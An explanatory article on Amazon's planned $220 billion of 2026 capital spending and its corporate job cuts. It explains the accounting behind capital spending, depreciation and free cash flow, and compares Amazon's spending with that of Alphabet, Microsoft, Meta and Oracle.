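# Amazon's $220 billion capital spending plan for 2026 and its corporate job cuts

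## What Amazon announced, and the accounting terms needed to read it

Amazon is an American company that sells goods online and, through its division Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents computing power and software to other organisations. It expects to spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it on data centres and chips for cloud computing and AI. Since October 2025 it has also cut more than 30,000 corporate jobs, which are office and technical posts, not the far more numerous warehouse and delivery jobs. Both facts were already public when headlines about a fairly small round of cuts in early October 2026 mentioned them together.

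### The October reports

On Wednesday 7 October Amazon confirmed that it had cut jobs, mainly in Stores, the division that oversees its shopping site. It said only that the number was small. An unnamed person quoted in Reuters' *Amazon Makes Fresh Job Cuts, Mainly in Retail Division* (2026), which followed a report by Business Insider, put it at "fewer than 1,000" white-collar workers. The cuts affected staff in the United States, India and the United Kingdom. A spokesperson told Reuters that Amazon had adjusted parts of Stores because the new structure would "better enable us to deliver on our priorities". That explanation did not mention AI or capital spending. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*, listed customer service, retail engineering and selling partner support (the teams that help outside merchants sell through Amazon) among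 those affected. Amazon had already cut some 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, and Betz (2026), in *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*, reported another round of fewer than 1,000 cuts in December.

"Fewer than 1,000" is an upper limit, but headlines made the figure sound more exact as the story spread. *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (Sinkewicz, 2026) says "nearly" in its headline and "fewer than" in the summary below it. *Amazon announces 1,000 corporate job cuts, primarily targeting retail division* (The News International, 2026) drops the qualifier from its headline. The true number could be 950 or 400, and either would fit Bishop's "hundreds".

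Some outlets then linked the cuts to the spending. Free Press Journal's headline was "Amazon Cuts Nearly 1,000 Jobs In India, US ...", while the article itself said the cuts came "despite" Amazon's AI plans. "As" means only that the two events happened at the same time, but "despite" hints that a company with this much to spend should be able to keep its staff.

The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (Kuai Keji) went much further, ending the headline of its article *巨头大换血！亚马逊不到一年裁员超3万* (2026) with the claim that all the money saved was going into AI. In support, the article cited Amazon's investment of up to a further $25 billion in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. But a stake in another company is not capital expenditure, so that investment is not part of the $220 billion. The article also did not compare either amount with the wages saved.

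Four months before October, Ziyauddin (2026), in *Amazon Lays Off 30,000 Employees In 8 Months*, had already paired the job cuts with the spending plan, which was then $200 billion.

### What the $220 billion figure is

The $220 billion figure in those headlines was ten weeks old. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, gave it on 30 July 2026, on the investor call that followed the second-quarter results. *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (Gerut, 2026) reports that he was raising an earlier forecast of $200 billion because memory had become more expensive. Amazon left the figure out of that day's press release. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that on 29 October, three weeks after the job cuts, Jassy told investors he still expected to spend $220 billion, so Amazon disclosed no new spending decision alongside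 the cuts.

Amazon had already spent most of the $220 billion by the time it announced the job cuts. In its second-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported $98.4 billion of purchases of property and equipment in the first half of the year, less $2.1 billion recovered from sales and incentives. In *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, 鲍 (2026) put third-quarter capital spending at $75.9 billion. These figures total about $172 billion by 30 September, a week before Amazon confirmed the cuts.

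The $220 billion is a forecast of capital spending by the whole company in calendar year 2026, so the phrase "AI investment" is also misleading, because it suggests a separate fund for AI. In February, Amazon originally forecast "about $200 billion in capital expenditures across Amazon" and named chips, robotics and low-orbit satellites as well as AI. D'Innocenzio likewise counts robots, semiconductors and satellites in the $220 billion.

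It is fair to describe the spending as mostly for AI and cloud computing, but not as "a $220 billion AI fund". In the transcript of the July call that the software company VectorShift published, Jassy says that the majority of the planned $200 billion would support AI and AWS. Amazon also attributes the growth in its purchases primarily to AI.

### Three segments and two kinds of staff

Amazon divides its accounts into three segments: AWS, North America and International. The last two split the rest of the business by geography: online and physical shops, fees from outside sellers, advertising, and subscriptions such as Prime. The table gives the segments' results for the third quarter of 2026, in billions of dollars, from Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Operating income is the profit from running the business, before interest,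 tax and gains or losses on investments.

| Segment | Sales | Operating income | Operating income as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 112.9 | 8.7 | 7.7% |
| International | 43.1 | 1.6 | 3.7% |
| AWS | 46.0 | 17.8 | 38.7% |
| Whole company | 201.9 | 28.1 | 13.9% |

AWS brought in less than a quarter of Amazon's sales but nearly two-thirds of its operating income, and it receives most of the capital spending. Most of the October job cuts fell in Stores, which is an internal division, not a segment. Its sales are reported under the North America and International segments.

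So the October job cuts fell mainly outside the business that Amazon is spending the most to expand. That alone doesn't show whether the cuts helped fund the expansion, since Amazon can still spend money saved in customer service on servers. The Free Press Journal, citing Business Insider, reported that AWS recruiters had approached former employees, including some Amazon had laid off, about jobs in AI and cloud computing.

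At the end of June Amazon had 1,595,000 full-time and part-time employees, not counting contractors and temporary workers. Amazon does not say in its quarterly results how many of them are corporate staff. 快科技 divided 30,000 job cuts by a total of roughly this size and got 1.9% of the workforce. The arithmetic is correct, but the denominator should be corporate staff, because the cuts fell on them and most of Amazon's employees work in warehouses and delivery. Total headcount rose by 19,000 in the first half of 2026, even though that period began with a large round of corporate cuts.

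### Cash, profit and a $100 server

Capital expenditure, or capital spending, is money spent on assets that last for years, such as buildings, servers and robots. Amazon's $220 billion forecast is for cash capital expenditure, which is the cash it pays for property and equipment, minus what it receives from selling such assets and from incentives. This measure excludes leased assets. In the twelve months to June, Amazon took on $24.9 billion of assets under operating leases and another $4.0 billion of property and equipment under finance leases.

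Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over the years a company expects to use it. If a company buys a server for $100 and expects it to last five years, it pays the $100 at once but subtracts only $20 from profit each year. Jassy put the useful life of Amazon's servers at five to six years or more, and said that a data centre brings in money for more than thirty. If the company spends $100 on a building and spreads the cost over thirty years, the charge is only $3.33 a year.

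Now suppose the company collects $150 a year from customers and pays $70 in wages, with no taxes or other costs. Its operating cash flow, the cash the business generates before capital spending, is $80 a year. Free cash flow is what remains after capital spending.

| | Year 1, with a server purchase | The same year, with wages cut by $10 | Year 2, with no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from customers | $150 | $150 | $150 |
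| Wages | –$70 | –$60 | –$70 |
| Operating cash flow | $80 | $90 | $80 |
| Purchase of server | –$100 | –$100 | $0 |
| Free cash flow | –$20 | –$10 | $80 |
| Depreciation (no cash involved) | –$20 | –$20 | –$20 |
| Operating income | $60 | $70 | $60 |

In the first column, the company makes a profit of $60 but ends the year with $20 less cash than it began with, because it has paid the full price of a server that will last five years and deducted only one year's share of that price from its profit.

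Wages are accounted for differently because the company uses up the work as it pays for it. A wage bill reduces cash and profit by the same amount in the same year, so the $10 cut in the second column improves both lines by $10. If the company had instead spent $10 less on the server, buying one for $90, free cash flow would also have improved by $10, but profit would have improved by only $2 that year and $2 in each of the next four. A manager trying to protect this year's profit therefore gains five times as much from cutting a dollar of wages as from cutting a dollar of server spending, although both save the same amount of cash.

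Amazon pays some of its staff costs in shares. These awards came to $19.3 billion in the twelve months to June. They reduce profit but use no cash, so cutting a job paid partly in shares saves Amazon less cash than it adds to profit.

Depreciation also builds up. If the company in the example buys a new $100 server every year, the yearly charge rises from $20 to $40, $60 and $80, then reaches $100 in the fifth year. When a company rapidly increases its capital spending, the spending therefore reduces its cash long before it has its full effect on profit. Amazon is in this position. Over the twelve months to June, its cash capital expenditure was $169.0 billion, while its depreciation and amortisation was $75.2 billion, including charges for video content and leased assets as well as for its own buildings and machines.

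The same gap explains how Amazon could report both its highest operating margin ever and a large outflow of cash in its 29 October release. Over the trailing twelve months (the four most recent quarters), operating cash flow rose 29% to $168.3 billion, according to Newsroom America, while free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion. The terms are easy to confuse. The Associated Press, which published D'Innocenzio's report, corrected an earlier version that said cash flow "fell to" $42.4 billion.

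Operating income is a better guide here than net income, the profit figure that usually leads the news. Amazon's net income for the second quarter was $62.6 billion, but that included $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains, primarily on its investments in Anthropic. These gains don't measure what Amazon saves on wages or spends on servers, and Amazon subtracts them when it calculates operating cash flow.

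### Five claims about the link

With these terms, readers can separate several claims that the headlines combine. The claims need different evidence, and more than one could be true of the same round of cuts.

- The cuts pay for the spending. This is a claim about cash, and it is the one that 快科技 made. It stands or falls on how the wages saved compare with the $220 billion and with Amazon's other sources of money.
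- The cuts protect profits from the spending. Here the comparison is with the yearly rise in depreciation, a much smaller number than the purchases themselves. Savings that would hardly register in the budget for data centres might still matter to operating income.
- The cuts reassure investors. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading on 29 October, when, by D'Innocenzio's account, investors were worried about how much cash it was burning. Job cuts might calm such worries as a sign of discipline even if they saved very little, so the evidence to look for is in share prices and in what investors say.
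- AI does the work of the people dismissed. This links the cuts to the technology and not to the bill for it. A company could replace staff with AI that it rents from someone else and never build a data centre. The claim also invites "AI-washing", which means blaming or crediting AI for job cuts that have other causes.
- The two merely coincide. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chairman, has put the cuts down to over-hiring during the pandemic, when customers stuck at home ordered far more online. If he is right, Amazon would have had reason to cut these jobs even if it had not been building data centres.

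## What the $220 billion pays for

Amazon gives no breakdown of the $220 billion, but its executives have described where most of it will go. In February, when the forecast was still $200 billion, Jassy said the money would go "predominantly in AWS", for both AI and ordinary cloud work, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Q4 Results Show Agentic Shopping Push Beyond AI Spending* (2026). In July he said the majority would support AI and AWS. In October Brian Olsavsky, the chief financial officer, said most of it was for AWS, as 陆 (2026) reported in *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出“吓坏”华尔街*. In these statements, neither executive gave a percentage or separated AI from the rest of the cloud business.

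Amazon's 2025 annual report has more detail, but it covers 2025 spending. Data centres probably account for a larger share in 2026, so the 2025 figures are only a rough guide.

### How much goes to AWS

AWS received 68% of the property and equipment that Amazon added in 2025, or $96.5 billion of $142.4 billion, up from 51% in 2023 and 62% in 2024, according to the *Segment Information* note in Amazon's annual report. The North America segment received $35.9 billion in 2025, International $7.6 billion and the corporate centre $2.3 billion. The $142.4 billion total is higher than that year's cash capital expenditure of $128 billion, mainly because it includes equipment that Amazon had received but not yet paid for.

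These figures allow a rough estimate of AWS's share in 2026. If AWS receives the same 68% of the $220 billion, it gets about $149 billion. If the rest of the company spends what it did in 2025, about $46 billion, AWS gets about $174 billion, or 79%. Amazon's descriptions fit either figure.

Amazon's property and equipment has already shifted toward AWS. At the end of 2023, the North America segment held $93.6 billion after depreciation and AWS held $72.7 billion. By the end of 2025, North America held $122.0 billion and AWS held $190.1 billion.

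### Why there is no figure for AI

Spending most of the money on "AI and AWS" does not necessarily mean spending most of it on AI, because the two only partly overlap. AWS also rents out storage, databases and ordinary computing, which Amazon calls its core services, and Amazon's shopping business uses AI too.

Amazon comes closest to giving a figure for AI spending in its third-quarter results. Amazon (2026) reported that its purchases of property and equipment over the latest twelve months, net of sales and incentives, were $94.8 billion higher than in the previous twelve, and that the increase "primarily reflects investments in artificial intelligence". If "primarily" means more than half, AI accounted for at least $47 billion of the increase. Total AI spending was probably far higher, since Amazon spent about $211 billion in that period and was already buying AI equipment the year before.

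Even Amazon might struggle to separate its AI spending exactly from the rest. In the July call, transcribed in full in Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Jassy said that two kinds of AI work run mostly on CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in any server. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The other is when AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, use software tools. A server bought from the same budget could handle a bank's payments one day and an AI agent's web searches the next.

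### Servers, buildings and unfinished sites

Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, also from the 2025 annual report, group the company's property by type. The table shows the original cost, in billions of dollars, of all the property Amazon owned at the end of each year, including warehouses and offices.

| Type of property | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
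| Servers and networking equipment | 113.2 | 172.5 | 59.3 |
| Land and buildings | 123.0 | 155.1 | 32.1 |
| Construction in progress | 46.6 | 71.7 | 25.1 |
| Heavy equipment | 52.2 | 65.5 | 13.3 |
| Other equipment, mostly for warehouses | 53.5 | 63.4 | 9.9 |
| Other assets | 5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Total | 394.1 | 534.1 | 140.0 |

Servers and networking equipment made up 42% of the increase. Their share of what Amazon bought was probably larger, because the table shows the change after disposals and servers wear out sooner than buildings. Amazon combines AI accelerators (chips built for training or running AI models), ordinary servers and the network gear that connects them into one figure. It also combines land and buildings.

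Amazon does not report power equipment separately. It describes heavy equipment as mainly supporting the infrastructure of its warehouses and data centres, so that category probably includes the electrical and cooling plant, along with machinery unrelated to computing.

Jassy told investors in July that Amazon starts spending on a data centre about two years before it can install servers there. It buys the servers only a few months before it switches them on. Amazon is therefore spending some of the $220 billion on buildings that will earn nothing until 2027 or 2028, and much of the rest on servers that customers can rent within months.

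Amazon could also cut spending on servers and networking equipment more easily than spending on buildings already under construction. "If the demand isn't there, we won't spend the capital," Jassy said of the equipment.

### Warehouses, robots and satellites

Outside AWS, the largest share goes to the shopping and delivery business. The North America and International segments together added $43.5 billion of property and equipment in 2025. That figure includes servers as well as warehouses and machinery, because Amazon charges each segment for the servers it uses, and its shopping sites need many.

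Part of this spending goes to robots. Olsavsky said in July that Amazon was refitting existing warehouses with its latest technology and expected to more than double its fleet of robotic arms in 2026, naming two models, Cardinal and Sparrow. He gave no price. These machines do warehouse work, so they have little direct connection to the office jobs Amazon has cut.

Amazon's satellite internet network, Amazon Leo, had close to 400 satellites in orbit in July, which Jassy said was enough to start an initial service this year. It is unclear how much of the $220 billion goes to Leo, partly because of how Amazon accounts for launches. At the end of 2025, Amazon was still treating its launch deposits as an operating cost, charged against profit when each rocket went up. It said it would move the deposits into property and equipment once the service was commercially viable. If that happens in 2026,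 some launch costs that would have reduced profit immediately will probably count as capital spending instead.

Electricity is one of two other large costs of the expansion that fall mostly outside the $220 billion, because power is a running cost, like wages. Amazon secures power for its present and future operations through contracts, some of which last 20 years. At the end of 2025, the contracts it has to value as financial derivatives covered about 200 million megawatt-hours. Amazon can generally cancel such a contract for a fixed penalty, which may mean repaying the supplier for new construction.

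The other is the pay of the engineers who write the software. Companies can treat some software development as an asset and spread its cost over several years, but Amazon said the amounts it treated this way were "not significant". So dismissing a software engineer reduces Amazon's operating costs but not the $220 billion.

### From $200 billion to $220 billion

On 30 July Jassy raised the forecast by 10% and said "the higher cost of memory" was "pushing this number up". Memory chips hold the data that a processor is working on, and every server needs them. Later in the call he said that hard drives and solid-state drives, which store data for longer, had also become more expensive.

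On that account, the extra $20 billion buys the same equipment at higher prices. Jassy's comments about capacity on the same call fit this explanation. He said that Amazon was still on the construction schedule it had set some quarters earlier, and that even $220 billion would not provide enough capacity to meet demand in 2026. If Amazon had decided to build more, he would have had good reason to tell the investors who were asking about capacity.

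Amazon has not said how much it spends on memory, so outsiders can only roughly estimate what its explanation implies. If servers and networking equipment made up 42% of the original $200 billion, as they did of the increase in Amazon's property in 2025, Amazon had planned to spend about $84 billion on them. Another $20 billion would raise that spending by nearly a quarter. Memory is only one component of a server, so its price would need to have risen by much more than a quarter to account for the full amount. That would be a very sharp increase, and some of the $20 billion may have other causes.

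Amazon can pass on only part of the increase. Jassy told Wells Fargo analyst Ken Gawrelski that prices in signed AWS contracts are fixed for the length of the contract, and that Amazon takes its costs into account when it negotiates new ones. So if Amazon has promised capacity at a fixed price but hasn't yet bought the servers, more expensive memory reduces its margin.

The revision also affects any comparison with the job cuts, because Amazon raised its planned spending for the year by $20 billion in one announcement on account of a component's price, and no staffing decision could have prevented that increase.

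### The pace of spending in 2026

Amazon's spending has risen in each quarter of 2026 so far. The last row of the table shows what remains if the company spends exactly $220 billion.

| Quarter of 2026 | Cash capital expenditure ($ billion) | Running total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| Second | 53.1 | 96.3 |
| Third | 75.9 | 172.2 |
| Fourth, implied by the forecast | 47.8 | 220.0 |

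The first figure comes from Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly filing for January to March, and equals $44.2 billion of purchases less $1.0 billion from sales and incentives. Olsavsky gave the second and third figures on calls with investors.

Amazon's published results confirm the third-quarter figure. In the twelve months to September, Amazon had operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion, so its capital spending was $210.7 billion. That is $41.7 billion more than in the twelve months to June, when it spent $169.0 billion. The later period includes the third quarter of 2026 instead of the third quarter of 2025, when Amazon spent $34.2 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Spending in the third quarter of 2026 was therefore $41.7 billion higher than a year earlier, or $75.9 billion.

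To finish the year at $220 billion, Amazon would have to spend 37% less in the fourth quarter than in the third. If it spent the same amount as in the third quarter, the year's total would be about $248 billion. Jassy nevertheless kept the forecast on the 29 October call. 陆 and 鲍 both reported on the call, but neither mentions a reason for the implied drop.

Jassy probably had a good idea of the outcome. The quarter was four weeks old, and a company that orders servers a few months ahead should know most of what it will pay for by December.

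The timing of payments may account for some of the drop. Cash capital expenditure counts equipment when Amazon pays for it, which can be months after delivery. In the first quarter, the amount Amazon owed for property and equipment it had already received rose by $9.9 billion, so it took in about $54 billion of new assets while paying $44 billion. Amazon may pay some of those bills in the third quarter, and it may not pay for equipment delivered in December until 2027. Spending could therefore drop at the end of the year even if Amazon kept installing machines at the same pace.

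The forecast could also be too low. In October 2025 MarketBeat reported that Amazon expected to spend about $125 billion that year, and Amazon spent $128 billion. If it exceeded its 2026 forecast by the same percentage, it would spend about $225 billion, which would still fit a forecast of "about" $220 billion, but a total near $248 billion would be too high to fit.

### Power capacity and chips

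Data centre operators usually measure capacity by the electricity a site can draw, because power limits how many chips it can run. Amazon expects to double its 2025 power capacity by the end of 2027. Jassy said in July that the company was on track.

Doubling in two years means growing by about 41% a year. Jassy expects AWS sales to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which is consistent with that rate. Sales and power capacity need not grow at exactly the same rate, since newer chips can do more work with the same electricity, and prices change.

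On the October call, Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. That is roughly 6,200 chips a day, or 2.25 million a year if the pace held. D'Innocenzio quotes him on demand for the new capacity: "Customers are gobbling it up." The installation rate shows the scale of the work but is a poor guide to its cost, because AI accelerators differ widely in price and power.

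Some of those accelerators come from Nvidia, the leading supplier, and others are Trainium chips, which Amazon designs itself. Amazon also designs Graviton, a general-purpose CPU. Jassy said that the two largest AI laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI, had made multiyear, multi-gigawatt commitments to Trainium. By April, customers had committed more than $225 billion to Trainium, and its latest version, Trainium3, was almost fully booked, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

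Amazon's own chips affect how much computing the $220 billion can buy. A company that designs its own processors avoids paying another designer's profit margin but has to pay for the design work. Jassy claims that Graviton offers up to 30% to 40% more performance for the money than other CPUs. He is describing a product his company sells, but he also said that 98% of the 1,000 largest customers of EC2, the AWS service that rents out servers, run some of their work on Graviton. Customers' commitments to buy Graviton and Trainium capacity had each grown more than twentyfold in a year, according to an October report.

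Customers currently rent Trainium in Amazon's data centres, so Amazon has to buy and house every chip they use. Jassy reportedly said in October that Amazon intended to offer Trainium outside AWS in late 2027. If Amazon sells chips for use in other companies' data centres, it will treat them as goods for sale, and the buyers will have to pay for the buildings and power equipment.

### What Amazon has said about 2027

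According to 陆, Olsavsky told investors in October that Amazon expected its capital spending to rise significantly in 2027. He gave no figure. Spending for a full year at the pace of the third quarter of 2026 would total about $304 billion.

In July, Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak asked whether Amazon could begin to slow its spending on data centre buildings in 2027. Jassy said customers had already reserved most of the capacity Amazon would add in 2027 and quite a bit of its capacity for 2028, but he did not say yes or no. Earlier in the call, he said he expected demand to exceed supply in 2027 as well.

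Some of those reservations bind customers for much longer. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses them, according to *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026). Amazon has to start paying in 2026 for many of the buildings it needs to serve customers in 2028. Part of next year's increase therefore comes from commitments it has already made.

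## How the sum compares with Amazon's earlier years and with other large cloud companies

Amazon forecasts $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, about 71% more than the $128.3 billion it spent in 2025. The increase alone, nearly $92 billion, is more than its capital spending in any year before 2025.

### Amazon's spending since 2019

The table uses cash capital expenditure throughout, the same measure as the forecast. For 2024 and 2025, this is Amazon's reported operating cash flow minus its reported free cash flow. EcomCrew's *Amazon Q4 2025 Earnings Surge on AWS Growth and AI Investment* gives the sales for those two years. Figures for 2019 to 2023 come from Amazon's earlier annual reports.

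Because 2026 is not over, the table's last row uses the $828.9 billion in sales that analysts expected in August, according to *Amazon postQ* (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026). Its operating cash flow figure covers the twelve months to September. Dollar amounts are in billions.

| Year | Capital spending | Change on year | Sales | Spending as a share of sales | Operating cash flow | Spending as a share of operating cash flow |
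|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 12.7 | | 280.5 | 4.5% | 38.5 | 33% |
| 2020 | 35.0 | +176% | 386.1 | 9.1% | 66.1 | 53% |
| 2021 | 55.4 | +58% | 469.8 | 11.8% | 46.3 | 120% |
| 2022 | 58.3 | +5% | 514.0 | 11.3% | 46.8 | 125% |
| 2023 | 48.1 | –17% | 574.8 | 8.4% | 84.9 | 57% |
| 2024 | 77.7 | +61% | 638.0 | 12.2% | 115.9 | 67% |
| 2025 | 128.3 | +65% | 716.9 | 17.9% | 139.5 | 92% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 220 | +71% | 828.9 | 26.5% | 168.3 | 131% |

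The first surge, from 2020 to 2022, was largely spending on warehouses, as Amazon roughly doubled its warehouse network to keep up with pandemic orders. During those years it also did the hiring that Bezos now considers excessive. In 2023 Amazon spent less on warehouses and delivery, and its total capital spending fell by 17%. It also cut thousands of corporate jobs that year, so Amazon has cut jobs both when capital spending was falling and when it was rising.

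The second surge began in 2024, and the money has gone mostly to data centres. Spending grew by more than 60% in both 2024 and 2025, and the 2026 plan implies only slightly faster growth. But because the base is now much larger, the plan would add $92 billion in 2026, compared with increases of $51 billion in 2025 and $30 billion in 2024.

Amazon's capital spending also exceeded its operating cash flow in 2021 and 2022, but that was because operating cash flow fell by almost a third in 2021. If it had stayed at the 2020 level of $66.1 billion, it would have covered capital spending in both years. In 2026 operating cash flow is the highest in Amazon's history and still rising, but capital spending is rising faster. Based on the first-quarter results from Amazon (2026), capital spending was 99% of operating cash flow in the year to March. It rose to 105% in the year to June and 125% in the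 year to September.

Most of the growth in Amazon's capital spending forecast for 2026 came in the first nine months. Amazon spent $89.9 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025), and $172.2 billion in the same months of 2026, a 92% increase. The $220 billion forecast leaves $47.8 billion for the fourth quarter, only about 24% more than a year earlier.

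On the table's measure, spending grows seventeenfold between 2019 and 2026. This overstates the rise because the measure excludes finance leases, which work much like buying on credit. In 2019 Amazon obtained $13.7 billion of property and equipment through these leases, more than it bought with cash.

Amazon has since largely stopped using these leases, and acquired only $4.0 billion of assets through them in the twelve months to June 2026. With the leases included, the total rose from about $26 billion to about $224 billion, or roughly eight and a half times. Amazon kept paying for the old leases for years. Its cash flow figures published in 2024 imply that it repaid $5.5 billion in the year to September 2023 and $2.8 billion in the following year.

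### Four rivals in the autumn of 2026

Amazon's main rivals in cloud computing are Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, builds data centres on a similar scale, mostly for its own services. Oracle is much smaller but now builds very large sites for AI companies, including the one where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra.

The table gives each company's latest forecast and quarterly results, in billions of dollars. The quarters ended on 30 September, except Oracle's, which ended on 31 August.

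| Company | Forecast capital spending for 2026 | Latest quarter | Share of that quarter's revenue | Free cash flow | Outlook for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 220 | 75.9 | 38% | –42.4 over twelve months | A significant rise, no figure |
| Alphabet | 195 to 205 | 51.4 | 40% | –9.1 in the quarter, +19.7 over twelve months | 300, by one report; company to give details next quarter |
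| Microsoft | about 170 | 45.2 | 49% | Positive | Free cash flow to stay positive in the year to June 2027 |
| Meta | 135 to 145 | 34.9 | 54% | –2.1 in the quarter | No spending forecast reported |
| Oracle | 90 to 95 (year to May 2027) | 28.5 | 147% | –5.4 in the quarter | Current forecast runs to May 2027 |

Alphabet is the closest to Amazon in dollars. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculated that Alphabet must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan. Its quarterly spending has more than doubled in a year and has risen from 23.4% to 40.3% of revenue.

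Capital spending and a fall in operating cash flow both contributed to Alphabet's negative free cash flow. Operating cash flow fell by 13% to $42.3 billion because the company put more cash into inventory and other working capital. If operating cash flow had stayed at the previous year's $48.4 billion, the shortfall would have been $2.9 billion instead of $9.1 billion. Over twelve months, Alphabet spent about 89% of its operating cash flow on capital projects, while Amazon spent 125%.

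The $300 billion figure for 2027 comes from Gerut (2026), *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. She doesn't make clear whether it is Alphabet's forecast or an outside estimate. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, said only that more details on capital spending would follow in the fourth quarter.

Microsoft is the only one of the five whose spending has come in below expectations. *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts the company would spend about $170 billion in calendar 2026. *微软，业绩全面超预期*, from the Chinese financial news service 财联社 (2026), puts the company's earlier forecast at $175 billion. Hood said the September quarter's figure reflected delays in capacity that other companies were due to deliver, so the lower number is not a sign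 of weak demand. She expects Microsoft to spend more than $50 billion in the current quarter.

In October, Meta narrowed its capital spending forecast by raising the bottom of the range from $130 billion to $135 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Its free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion a year later.

Oracle spends the most relative to its size. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $19.3 billion and capital spending of $28.5 billion. 凤凰网科技's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026) puts capital spending a year earlier at $8.5 billion.

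Free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion, so Oracle's operating cash flow must have been about $23 billion, which is more than its revenue. This is probably because some customers paid before Oracle booked the sales. Oracle told analysts that some of its AI customers prepay or bring their own hardware.

### Why the headline figures are not directly comparable

These forecasts cover different twelve-month periods. Microsoft's financial year runs from July to June, so July to September 2026 is Amazon's third quarter of 2026 but Microsoft's first quarter of fiscal 2027. Hood's $170 billion is for the calendar year, as Amazon's figure is, but a headline about Microsoft's "2027 spending" may describe a year that began in July 2026. Oracle's financial year starts in June. Its forecast of $90 billion to $95 billion, which *Oracle Q1 Results* (Holloway, 2026) also gives, leaves out the first five months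 of 2026 and includes the first five of 2027.

Companies also treat leases differently. Microsoft's headline figure includes assets obtained through finance leases. Meta counts the principal it repays on such leases, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Amazon's cash measure excludes leases. If each company acquired a $100 server through a five-year finance lease, Microsoft would add the full $100 at the start, Meta would add roughly $20 a year, and Amazon would add nothing.

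The difference can affect growth rates as well as totals. Microsoft's capital spending rose by 30% in the September quarter. 财联社 reported that its cash purchases grew faster, partly because finance leases made up a smaller share of the total. Comparing Microsoft's 30% with Amazon's 122% therefore exaggerates the gap, though not by enough to explain most of it.

On its September call, Oracle forecast capital spending of $90 billion to $95 billion but "net cash" capital spending of no more than $70 billion for the same year, as 龙玥 (2026) reported in *甲骨文电话会*. Its revenue would be at least $90 billion. At that minimum, the first figure would equal or exceed revenue, while the second would be at most about 78% of it. The second is probably closer to Amazon's measure, which also subtracts some money received, such as incentives, but the two companies may not subtract the same things.

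Capital spending excludes hardware made for sale, which counts as inventory. Alphabet now sells complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs. Rijo found that Alphabet put $11 billion of cash into inventory in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet did not explain the increase, but if most of it was TPU systems, its capital spending understates how much AI hardware it is paying for. Amazon's capital spending will have the same gap if it starts selling Trainium chips in late 2027.

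The companies also buy different things. About 75% of Microsoft's spending in the September quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, up from half in the same quarter a year before. Amazon's total covers warehouses, robots and satellites as well as data centres, while its rivals have no delivery business of comparable size.

### Amazon's total without the shopping business

The last difference affects the ranking most, but it can be roughly corrected for. AWS will probably receive between $149 billion and $174 billion of the $220 billion. Adding Amazon's finance leases, about $4 billion a year, would make that range more comparable with Microsoft's figure, which includes finance leases.

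Amazon's cloud business would spend between $153 billion and $178 billion, compared with about $170 billion at Microsoft and about $200 billion at Alphabet. Excluding the shopping business puts Amazon behind Alphabet, while leases hardly change the result.

This correction is somewhat unfair to Amazon because it excludes the servers that run Amazon's shopping sites, and nobody has made the equivalent subtraction for its rivals. Google's data centres also serve Search and YouTube, and Microsoft's total covers the whole company, including Xbox. Still, the correction is a reason not to use the $220 billion to judge how much more Amazon is building for AI than Alphabet or Microsoft.

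### Reconciling the published totals

Fortune has published two totals that seem to disagree. In July, Gerut wrote that hyperscalers (companies that run very large data centres worldwide) and cloud providers had committed more than $800 billion to data centres and AI infrastructure. In October, Herrera wrote that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta would spend more than $700 billion in 2026. The difference might suggest that the companies had cut $100 billion from their plans.

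The July total could be higher than the October one because it covers more companies. The four companies' current forecasts add up to between $720 billion and $740 billion, which fits the October total. Adding Oracle's $90 billion to $95 billion gives $810 billion to $835 billion, which fits the July total. Gerut did not list the companies in her total or say which year it covered, so Oracle may not account for the whole difference.

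A third total falls between them. Melissa Otto, head of research at Visible Alpha, an S&P Global service that collects analysts' forecasts, put technology infrastructure spending at $404 billion in 2025 and $790 billion in 2026, and expects $1.2 trillion in 2027. Her 2026 figure is close to the four companies' total plus Oracle's $70 billion of net cash spending, though that may be a coincidence.

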